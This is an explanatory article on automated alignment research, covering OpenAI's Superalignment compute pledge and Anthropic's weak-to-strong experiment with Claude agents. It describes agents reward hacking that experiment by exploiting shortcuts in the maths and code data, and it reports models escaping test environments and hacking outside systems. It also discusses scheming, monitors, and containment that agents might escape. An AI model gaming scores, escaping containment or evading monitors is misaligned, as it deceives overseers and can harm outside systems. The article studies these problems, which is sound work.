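# What institutions need for AI-automated alignment research to make real progress

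## Automated alignment research and the dispute over what limits it

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Researchers change the examples or rewards from which a model learns so that it stops, for example, flattering its users or cheating on programming tasks. They also test models, because a model that behaves well while people watch may behave differently elsewhere. Capability research, by contrast, makes AI systems more able, whether or not they become better aligned.

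An AI agent is a language model with tools and permission to use them over many steps. Given a research question, an agent can code an experiment, run it on a cluster of chips, read the results and choose what to try next. Automated alignment research is alignment research in which agents propose ideas, run experiments or judge results, while people do less and less of the work. The leading AI companies are counting on it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra described what is essentially their shared safety plan. Once AI begins to automate AI research, they plan to redirect much of that AI labour from building stronger systems to protecting against them.

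### Each generation helps align the next

Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, published an influential early version of the plan in March 2022 on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Leike reasoned that people might be unable to solve the whole alignment problem, but might not have to. They could aim for a "minimal viable product", a start-up term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. Here that would be an AI system that speeds up research on aligning more capable systems and is aligned well enough for people to use. It would not need to surpass the best human experts, since software works faster than people and can pursue many ideas in parallel. It would not need perfect alignment either, as long as some of its output was useful and people could pick that part out. Leike expected they could, because judging an idea is often easier than having it, so a researcher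 could ask a model for a hundred proposals, or a million, and keep the best.

The proposal also had an economic rationale, because alignment teams in 2022 had more promising projects than people to carry them out, and automation would let an organisation get more alignment research by spending money on computing power. Leike saw two risks. A system that can do alignment research is close to one that can do AI research in general, so capability research might speed up even more. The plan would also stall if people could not tell a good alignment proposal from a bad one, even with AI help, though so would alignment research by humans. One early reply to *A minimal viable product for alignment* on the Alignment Forum, an online discussion site, supported the idea but warned that delegation could still fail in many ways, which made it worth doing alignment research in advance. The next year,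 OpenAI made a human-level AI alignment researcher the goal of a new team, as Leike explained in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the podcast AXRP.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, describe the plan as a chain. Many copies of the current model, Agent N, work with human researchers on ways to align its successor, Agent N+1. They then combine all the evidence into an overall safety assessment of how likely Agent N+1 is to be dangerously misaligned. Bowkis and colleagues express this as the probability that Agent N+1 is not "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that studies Agent N+2. The chain holds only if the first agent is not scheming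 and each step is small enough that Agent N can do the research that Agent N+1 requires.

Early on, people choose the questions and put together the safety assessment, while agents run experiments, build test environments and watch other models for bad behaviour. Later, agents devise new lines of research and new measures, and draft more and more of the assessments themselves. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human researchers at this stage to a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants.

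AI companies have automated some parts of research more than others. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides AI research into execution, review and decision-making, and collects what companies have disclosed about each. Agents now do most of the execution. Anthropic's model Claude, for example, writes more than 90 percent of the code that the company merges. Review is also becoming automated. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50. Decision-making is the least automated, and people still set the broad direction of research and authorise releases. These figures cover AI research of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to alignment research.

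### Tasks with a score and tasks without one

How far agents can go without people depends a good deal on the task. Outcome-gradable tasks, at one end of the spectrum, have results that a computer can score against a fixed measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents one such task, which was to find a way to train a strong model using supervision only from a weaker one. A computer can calculate how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full potential a method closes, so an agent can test a method, get a score, and try again.

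Fuzzy tasks, at the other end, have no clear criteria of success, and experts may disagree about them. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) gives the example of defining "deceptive alignment", which is roughly when a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. The task is to define the term precisely enough to write a test for it, and to be confident that the test catches the right thing. An agent can produce twenty definitions in a minute, but someone then has to judge, without a score to settle the question, which of them captures the worry that started the project.

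Leike calls the clear end of the spectrum "crisp", and Bowkis and colleagues adopt the word. Their term is slightly broader, because it includes any work on which experts reliably agree, whether or not a computer can score it.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why alignment research has more than its share of fuzzy tasks. A capability team trains a model, runs a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. An alignment team wants to know whether a model will do serious harm once deployed, but cannot safely give it the chance to. So the team studies substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, or weaker models that are safer to experiment on. The team must then judge what the results imply for the real system, and reviewers can miss mistakes in that judgement. Tasks that look gradable can also be fuzzy. For example, an agent that automatically searches for a model's bad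 behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

### Ability or institutions

One view is that alignment research is limited mainly by a shortage of able researchers, which better models will fix. Wen and colleagues start from this view, writing that the field has "far more exciting research directions than researchers". Leike, by then at Anthropic, made a fuller case in *Alignment is not solved*, a post written after Claude Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025. Claude was already writing almost all of the research code, running standard evaluations and training jobs mostly by itself, and doing most of the transcript reading. It had also passed the alignment team's research brainstorming interview. It seemed to Leike that a series of small improvements would produce a human-level automated researcher.

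Leike conceded that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, and that Anthropic had worked on such tasks for a good part of 2025 without much progress. But he argued that several areas of alignment research already have a usable measure. In others, researchers could write a scoring guide, let agents optimise against it, and tighten it until cheating became hard. Agents with poor research taste (the sense of which questions are worth asking) could try a great many things, and people could filter the findings. He added that decisions requiring taste took up only a very small fraction of the team's time.

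That final point proves less than it seems to, because a step that takes up a small part of the week today may take up most of it once the other steps are twenty times faster. A reader's reply to the post moves the argument from models to institutions. The reader wrote that human science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that a field staffed by copies of one model would lose that.

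If model ability is the limit, most alignment research will happen late, when models are most capable. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes a blunt version of this view, in which most of the safety work that matters will happen at "crunch time" and work done now is marginal. Its author finds the view unimaginative but not illogical. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, writes in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that a period of three months to three years might largely determine how AI turns out. He still favors preparing now, because powerful AI would greatly speed up thinking and experiments but might do little for some other things.

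*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), disputes what it calls the "big" version of the case for automated alignment research. This version holds that the ability of models limits the productivity of alignment research, so productivity will rise alongside the risks from more capable models. Some researchers and forecasters have inferred from this that most alignment work will happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that the big version rests on a critical error, because structural barriers rather than intelligence are the main bottleneck to meaningful automated alignment research, and beneficial progress depends on building institutional capacity.

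Institutional capacity here means the staff, money, computing power, checking procedures, rules and secure facilities that turn research effort into results others can rely on. Under this definition, the disagreement is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because one can accept that agents run experiments very well and still hold that structural barriers come first. Wen and colleagues observe a shortage of researchers, which fits either view. Better models end the shortage if the scarce people are those who write code and run experiments, but if they are those who choose questions and vouch for answers, faster agents leave more work waiting for them.

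Writing in March 2026, Africa argued that the main bottleneck was formalisation (turning a vague worry into a precise question) and strategic judgement, and did not expect AI to take over either within 18 months. This position does not fit neatly into either camp, because it starts from the limits of models but leads to advice for institutions. Africa advised funders to stop paying for people who implement experiments and to invest heavily in researchers with good taste and in the infrastructure that multiplies their work.

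### Which research agents take over first

The strong version of the claim requires alignment research to speed up in step with the risks. That may not happen, because agents will take over different kinds of research at different times. Africa names five properties that determine the order: how easily someone can verify the output, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the work draws together. On this basis, Africa expected agents to take over nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months, and open-ended technical work later. In formalisation, AI might make researchers about twice as productive, and strategic judgement would probably be taken over last.

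Verifiability looks like the most powerful of these properties, and results since March support this. Africa tentatively expected well-scoped mathematical work to lag 6 to 12 months behind machine-learning experiments. By September 2026 OpenAI had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, using around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that reading all the text the agents generated would take one person about 3,500 to 4,500 years full-time. Nobody had to read it all, because a machine verified the result. Defining deceptive alignment is surely a smaller intellectual feat, but no machine can check a proposed definition.

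Task length also matters, because agents master short tasks before long ones. METR, a research group, rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. Using its measurements, Africa estimated that in March 2026 frontier systems could complete tasks that take a person about 14.5 hours (possibly an overestimate), and that this length was doubling about every 129 days. The fact that agents master short tasks first may help alignment research, since many of its experiments only involve putting a model in a contrived situation and reading the response. Progress in capability research could meanwhile become slower to measure, because testing whether a model can handle a week's work may take a long time.

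Capability research has more papers and code for models to learn from than alignment research does, which makes it easier to automate. But testing a new idea for pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a large model, requires big training runs, and adding agents does not shorten the wait for chips. Alignment theory needs hardly any chips, so extra labour could speed it up directly if people had an easy way to check the results.

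The two fields can't be ranked cleanly, but verifiability, data and commercial incentives all favour capability research, and together they probably outweigh the other factors. If so, AI progress would speed up before alignment research does, and developers would have less time to use the better research agents when they arrive. This order could change, because people can build new ways to check alignment claims before the models that will need them exist. Africa thinks such checks would do more than anything else to speed up formalisation and strategic work.

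### How much faster agents speed up a project

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that does not speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. Pistillo and colleagues apply this to AI research, arguing that once agents do most of a process, the steps people still handle become the bottleneck.

Here is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that 80 percent of a project's time goes on work that agents can do 20 times faster than people, and 20 percent on human choice and checking. Write *h* for the human share, *a* for the agents' speed-up, and *c* for any increase in the human capacity to choose and check. Then

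$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{\frac{1-h}{a} + \frac{h}{c}}$$

With *h* = 0.2, *a* = 20 and *c* = 1, the agents' part shrinks from 0.80 of the original time to 0.04. The human part stays at 0.20, so the project takes 0.24 of the original time and is about 4.2 times faster.

| What changes | Agents' part | Human part | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents work 20 times faster | 0.04 | 0.20 | 4.2 |
| Agents work 40 times faster | 0.02 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
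| Agents are infinitely fast | 0 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Agents work 20 times faster, human capacity doubles | 0.04 | 0.10 | 7.1 |
| Agents work 20 times faster and take over half the human part | 0.045 | 0.10 | 6.9 |

Doubling the capacity to choose and check increases the project's pace by 71 percent, compared with 9 percent for doubling the speed of agents that are already fast.

Real laboratories show hints of this pattern. When agents work 20 times faster and nothing else changes, they sit idle for 0.20/0.24, or 83 percent, of the project. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. The match is partly luck, because sessions also wait when users have gone home or are busy with other sessions. According to an informal poll that Leike mentions, alignment managers around November 2025 would have given up 10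 to 25 percent of their headcount to keep their AI tools. A team that gets as much done with three quarters of its people is about 1.3 times as productive, a small gain given that the tools wrote almost all of its code. Models have improved a great deal since then, so today's figure may well be higher.

The formula rests on three assumptions. The first is that the steps are strictly sequential, with no checking while experiments run. The second is that doubling capacity halves the time, which is plausible for reviewing fifty separate results but much less so for one decision about strategy. The third is that the amount of checking stays constant. Agents that run ten times as many experiments will produce more to check, which would make the human part larger than 20 percent.

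The dispute depends most on the assumption that agents cannot take over the human share of the work. If they could reliably do half of it, the project would run 6.9 times faster, almost as good as doubling the human capacity. If they could do all of it, the project would run 20 times faster. Believers in the ability-limited view can fairly say that better models will do this. But someone has to establish that the agents' judgement deserves trust, and success on gradable tasks is limited evidence of that. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which reports an experiment on failures with ready-made measures, cautions that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Companies may not wait for better evidence. Pistillo and colleagues point out that each further step of automation brings a greater speed-up than the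 one before, so a company racing its competitors gives up more and more speed by keeping people involved.

### Five capacities

The value of the human share of the work, and whether agents can safely take it over, depends on five capacities. Organisation means having people who choose the questions and judge the answers, in teams that last long enough to finish their projects. Models can suggest questions, but a company still has to assign someone to choose among them. Funding and compute means having money to pay those people and chips to run agents and experiments. Alignment teams compete with capability teams and products for those chips.

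Verification is the capacity to tell a sound result from a merely convincing one. It includes independent reviewers, proof checkers, and held-out tests, which researchers do not see while they develop a method. Stronger models could probably add more to this capacity than to any other, provided that the checkers do not share the blind spots of the agents they check.

Governance is the rules and authority through which a finding changes what a developer does. Detection alone is not enough. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

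Infrastructure means secure places to run experiments, with records that agents cannot alter and containment they cannot escape. Alignment researchers need this more than most researchers do, because they sometimes make a model misbehave on purpose to study it. More capable models could help build the containment, but they would also be better at finding flaws in it.

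## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its promised computing power

OpenAI turned Leike's 2022 proposal into a company programme on 5 July 2023. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, announced a new team in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The team was to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. Training methods at the time relied on people to judge what a model did, and Leike and Sutskever expected those methods to fail once models became much smarter than the people judging them.

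The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power (compute) to align more capable systems step by step. Building a first researcher they could trust would take three kinds of work. First, the team would use AI systems to help grade tasks too hard for people to grade, and study how models behave on tasks that nobody can supervise. Second, it would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. Third, it would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. In a footnote, the team added that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it was solved.

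### What OpenAI pledged

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike called this "not a small amount" on Twitter, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, over four years, but the amount is hard to calculate. It would stay fixed while the company's total compute grew. "Secured" may have included chips on order as well as chips in use. The pledge could have meant 20 percent of that compute continuously for four years, or a single total spread over the period. OpenAI dedicated the compute to the alignment problem rather than to the Superalignment team and expected many teams to contribute, so work elsewhere in the company could count. The announcement did not name anyone to allocate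 the compute or report how much had been allocated.

Readers soon interpreted the promise in different ways. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, told its newsletter subscribers that the team had 20 percent of OpenAI's compute, without mentioning a fixed base. The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which confuses the compute that the 20 percent was measured against with the period over which it would be used. Nobody told the team itself whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth, according to a person familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune magazine investigation.

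Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI could use 100 units of compute in the first year and that its capacity doubled each year. It could then use 1,500 units over four years.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's capacity | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
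| 5% of the 2023 capacity, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| The same total, mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.3% |

The most generous reading of the promise gives 15 times as much compute as the least generous. The promise could plausibly be read as letting OpenAI save the compute for last, since the plan called for vast amounts only once there was an automated researcher to run. But under that reading, OpenAI could have given the effort very little for three years and still kept its word.

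### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent. Its compute came out of the company's ordinary budget, which management reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute for new projects, but management routinely rejected the team's requests. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, says the team got around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

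That figure is damning if the pledge meant 20 percent from the start, but it is about what the last row of the table allows for the first year, so it does not prove that OpenAI broke its word. The refusals are stronger evidence, because a company that keeps turning down requests for single projects doesn't look like one holding a large reserve for the same work.

Most of this evidence comes from anonymous insiders, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and five of Kahn's sources agreed. They said access got worse after November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. By these accounts, the team had lost its only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another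 source said the trouble had existed from the start, which would mean the boardroom fight cannot fully explain it.

In December 2023 the team released a paper on experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. Wen and colleagues later gave agents a version of the same problem. A source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, and the team never built its automated alignment researcher.

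### May 2024

Sutskever formally left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He complained about compute and, according to Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, also felt that the team had too little say over the company's work. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that their work would become part of broader research efforts.

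Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasised testing models under development over devising theoretical ways to make future models safe. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI also presented the change as a way to avoid keeping the researchers "cloistered", though Holmes thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. OpenAI's approach has some merit as a research strategy, since methods untested on real models can easily go wrong. But the change replaced a four-year project with work tied to the next release. Many of the people who might have continued the project also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks were gone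 by August.

### Two more years of reorganisation

OpenAI continued its alignment work but repeatedly changed who was responsible for it. In September 2024 it created a "mission alignment" team under Joshua Achiam. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls this team the successor to Superalignment, which seems to give it too much credit. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, its purpose was to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, and it had seven employees when OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026. OpenAI had also disbanded a team on readiness for human-level AI in October 2024, when that team's leader resigned.

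In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left during a larger merger. Safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose role expanded to cover research and safety. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that this would bring safety work into decisions about models and launches earlier and more directly. Critics said that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a product. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also broken up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, though OpenAI disputes this. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives one argument for such a move, which is that warnings sent to a central risk office can be filed and forgotten.

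Both sides have a point about influence, but merging the teams complicates a pledge of compute. Once alignment and capability researchers share managers and projects, it becomes harder to tell whose work a given chip is being used for. Reorganising also takes time, and this round was badly timed. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) notes that Wired described the alignment reorganisation as messy, and that it came just as OpenAI's models were found to have escaped their test environments and hacked outside systems.

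### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in the *Atlantic* that he had quit. He had spent three and a half years at the company, overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, according to Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026).

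In the essay, Robinson credited OpenAI's staff with ability and good intentions, but argued that a company which "sprints from one launch to the next" could not take enough care. Trial and error had served OpenAI well while mistakes did little harm. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or airlines, with several layers of protection, so that one person's slip could not cause a disaster. He warned that the industry still could not define alignment clearly, and that models were getting better at detecting tests.

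Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure that models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. There was some evidence for this, as OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Shelving a launch hurts a company commercially, so the decision counts against the idea that safety staff had no influence at all. It doesn't answer Robinson's complaint about the pace of work before a model reaches those tests.

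### A shortage of compute, or a plan nobody tried

OpenAI had chips but gave them to other work, so the Superalignment team lacked a secure claim on computing power. The team also lost its most influential leader halfway through. More compute would surely have helped with the ideas it had to drop, but nobody knows how far those ideas would have gone. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that compute was what limited alignment research.

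The models' ability was also a limit. In 2023 Leike said on the AXRP podcast that OpenAI had had little success getting GPT-4, then its best model, to do useful work on alignment. A fully funded team would probably have spent 2024 on groundwork, such as better ways to supervise and test models, while waiting for models strong enough to do the research. Leike took the idea to Anthropic, where later models did take over much of the work. So the failure at OpenAI is poor evidence against automated alignment research. The team lasted ten months of a planned 48 and never reached the central step of its plan, which was to run many automated researchers on a large share of the company's compute.

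Stronger models could not have made up for the missing compute, and might have made the shortage worse. They might get more out of each chip, but agents run on chips, so a team needs more compute for every task it moves from a person to an agent. Stronger models also make the same chips more valuable to capability teams and paying customers. Leike's economic argument for automation only works for a team that controls some compute.

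### Promise, budget and right

OpenAI promised the team computing power and then gave the team a budget line. Breaking a promise damages a company's reputation only if somebody notices, and those best placed to notice had a reason to stay silent. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI claw back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known of the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

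A budget line is better than a promise because it comes with actual chips, but it lasts only until the next budget, and the executives who set it have other urgent uses for the same hardware. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has competing uses for its compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, products and internal use, and states that demand has historically exceeded supply.

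An enforceable right would let someone other than those executives compel delivery. That could be a board committee, an outside funder with a contract or, under some current proposals, a regulator. The amount would need an unambiguous definition, such as a percentage of all the chip-hours the company uses each quarter. Gan models safety compute this way, as a share of a growing stock, so a constant 5 percent amounts to twice as much compute after six months. OpenAI's pledge was tied to a fixed base, so it would have shrunk as a share of the company's compute every time the company expanded. The right would also need a holder that management cannot dissolve, a usage record that the holder can inspect, and a penalty for falling short, such as a delay to the next large training run.

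Even then, someone has to decide what counts as alignment research. Gan points out that cloud providers can see whether chips are training a model or serving one, but telling safety research from capability research is harder, and genuine safety research can make models more capable. A company could meet a 20 percent rule partly by relabelling work it already does. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson, who had drafted safety rules for OpenAI, still blamed its culture rather than a missing rule. To challenge the labels, an inspector would need to understand the research and not depend on the company for a job.

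## Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment: a research problem built to be scored

In April 2026, Wen, Leike and three co-authors published a test of something the Superalignment team had planned but never reached. They gave a team of AI agents an open alignment problem whose outcomes could be graded, and let them work on it for five days with very little guidance.

### A weak model in place of a person

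The problem came from the Superalignment team's experiments. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) wanted to study how people could supervise models much smarter than themselves. If such a model writes a million lines of complicated code, for example, no reviewer can reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

In 2023 nobody had a model far smarter than its supervisors to experiment on, so Burns and colleagues used a small, weak model in place of the human supervisor and a larger, stronger one in place of the superhuman model. The weak model labels a set of examples, getting a fair number wrong, and the strong model trains on those labels. The strong model might learn to copy the weak model, mistakes included, or it might learn to do the task better than the weak model. The second is possible because the strong model has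 already learned a great deal from its earlier training on text, so even flawed labels might be enough to show it which task to do.

To measure how much better, Burns and colleagues used three scores on the same test: the weak teacher's score, the strong student's score after training on the teacher's labels, and the score the same student reaches after training on the true labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

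$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score with true labels} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of the answers right, and the student would get 80 percent right if trained with true labels. If the student gets 75 percent right with the teacher's labels, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, one that reaches 80 percent has a PGR of 1, and one that drops to 58 percent has a PGR of −0.1. The gap here is 20 points, so each extra point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR. If the gap were 5 points, each extra point would add 0.2, and luck would affect the score much more.

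The 2023 results varied a lot between tasks. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80 percent by encouraging the student to stick to its own confident answers even when the teacher disagreed. Students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap on the data that OpenAI used to teach ChatGPT which of two replies people prefer. That task is the closest of those tested to real alignment training, and Wen and colleagues gave their agents a very similar one.

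Burns and colleagues point out that their version of the problem may be easier than the real one. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what a human would say, so they could easily learn to imitate their human supervisors, whereas a strong model today may have learned little about the mistakes a small one typically makes. Today's models have also been trained on plenty of text in which people do the test tasks well, and no such text exists for superhuman work. A high PGR is therefore a sign that a method works under favourable conditions, but people might still fail to supervise a superhuman model with it.

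### The agents' laboratory

Wen and colleagues used two small models that anyone can download. The teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has four billion. The gap between them is large, but the teacher still does better than chance. A training run takes less than two hours, so an agent can test several ideas in a day.

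The researchers built three sets of problems, each problem with two possible answers. In the first set, a model has to say which of two chat replies people prefer. In the second, it has to say whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and in the third, whether a piece of code is correct. The researchers deliberately made some of the test data different from the training data. For example, the maths test included questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Wen and colleagues also tried to remove giveaways. They balanced correct and incorrect code at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't do well just by marking all code for hard problems as wrong.

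Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which Wen and colleagues call automated alignment researchers (AARs), did the research. Each had its own workspace, with ready-made functions for training models and working versions of methods people had already tried. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to common storage so they could build on each other's work. At first they had to search the findings through a query tool, and they missed useful ones they had no reason to look for. Sharing worked best when the human researchers copied every finding into each workspace and let the agents browse.

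None of the workspaces contained the correct answers. To score a method, an agent had to send its predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. Wen and colleagues also kept the important logs outside the workspaces, in case an agent deleted them by accident.

### From 0.23 to 0.97

Before the agents started, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers on the chat data. Their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents then worked for five days, or about 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. With the invented accuracies above, the student would get 79.4 percent of its answers right instead of 64.6, with a maximum of 80. The agents cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 an hour each.

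The comparison favoured the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also started with working versions of the human baselines and could invent new methods, while the two authors tuned old ones. Still, an organisation deciding whether to use agents mostly cares about what it gets for its money, and $18,000 is cheap for a near-perfect score on a problem like this.

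Most of the methods that Wen and colleagues describe are ways to decide which of the weak teacher's labels to believe.

| Method | How it works | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Look inside the strong model for a pattern that separates right answers from wrong ones, and favour the weak labels that agree with it. Then make small random changes to the model and keep those that make its answers confident and consistent when the two replies swap places. | 0.93 |
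| EM posterior | Estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, correct the labels using the strong model's own leanings, train on the result, and repeat. | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keep the half of the examples whose weak labels fit best with the way the strong model groups similar examples. | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Train first on the examples the weak teacher is most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. | 0.68 |

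The agents succeeded in many directions that the authors had expected to fail, so pursuing only the directions that looked promising would have discarded good ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. This supports Leike's argument that agents with poor taste could simply try many things, but only for tasks like this one, where a server can sort good ideas from bad with almost no human effort. On a fuzzy task, someone has to read each idea, so generating more ideas mainly leaves more waiting to be read.

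People could still follow what the agents had done. The methods grew more complicated early on, then stopped getting more complicated while the scores kept rising. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the methods took far less time than inventing them would have.

### Nine copies of one researcher

The researchers gave each agent a different starting direction in some runs and no direction in others. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes their description of the directions as "very ambiguous and short". One direction was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which means drawing out what a model knows without using labels. Agents without a direction soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They still reached almost three times the human score, but the agents with directions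 improved faster and reached more than four times the human score.

To track the crowding, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, and then calculated the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly things are spread. If a fraction $p_i$ of the agents is working in family $i$ at a given moment, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Nine agents in nine different families would have an entropy of about 3.2 bits. If six worked on self-training and three on filtering the data, it would be 0.9 bits, and if all nine worked on self-training, it would be zero. In the experiment, entropy fell quickly for the agents without directions, but separate directions kept it from collapsing.

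Copies of one model presumably have the same hunches about what will work. The shared forum may make their approaches even more alike, because every agent can see the current leader and try to improve on it. Giving each agent a separate direction makes it spend time on an approach it would otherwise have skipped, and nobody knew in advance which approach would work. The reader who replied to Leike's post had worried about a field staffed by copies of one model, and this experiment measured a small case of that problem. The remedy took only one short prompt per agent, but it only varied what the agents tried. If they shared a flaw in how they judged results, different starting points would probably not have removed it.

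Agents did worse with more detailed guidance. In some early runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many were again about self-training, and many that sounded principled did not work. A fixed routine of planning, coding and testing also did worse than no routine, because it pushed agents into full training runs before they had tried a version of the idea that needed little compute. Wen and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons at full scale, so the comparisons are weaker evidence than the main results.

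Besides setting the directions, people found a problem that could be scored, built the data for it, and worked out which of the agents' high scores were real. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leaves out this work when he describes setting the directions as "the only meaningful role a human played in this research".

### High scores without a solution

The agents often looked for ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. On the maths data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer every time, bypassing the weak teacher. On the coding data, agents wrote tests and ran the code to find out whether it worked. They also grouped the code samples by the AI model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were mostly wrong.

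These are sensible ways to check maths and code, but they contribute nothing to an experiment about a supervisor who has no such way to check. Wen and colleagues therefore let the agents do their research only on the chat data, and kept the maths and coding data for testing finished ideas. Testing a method on a different kind of data is the usual way to find out whether it exploits quirks of the original data, but that had failed here because the shortcuts worked on the different data as well.

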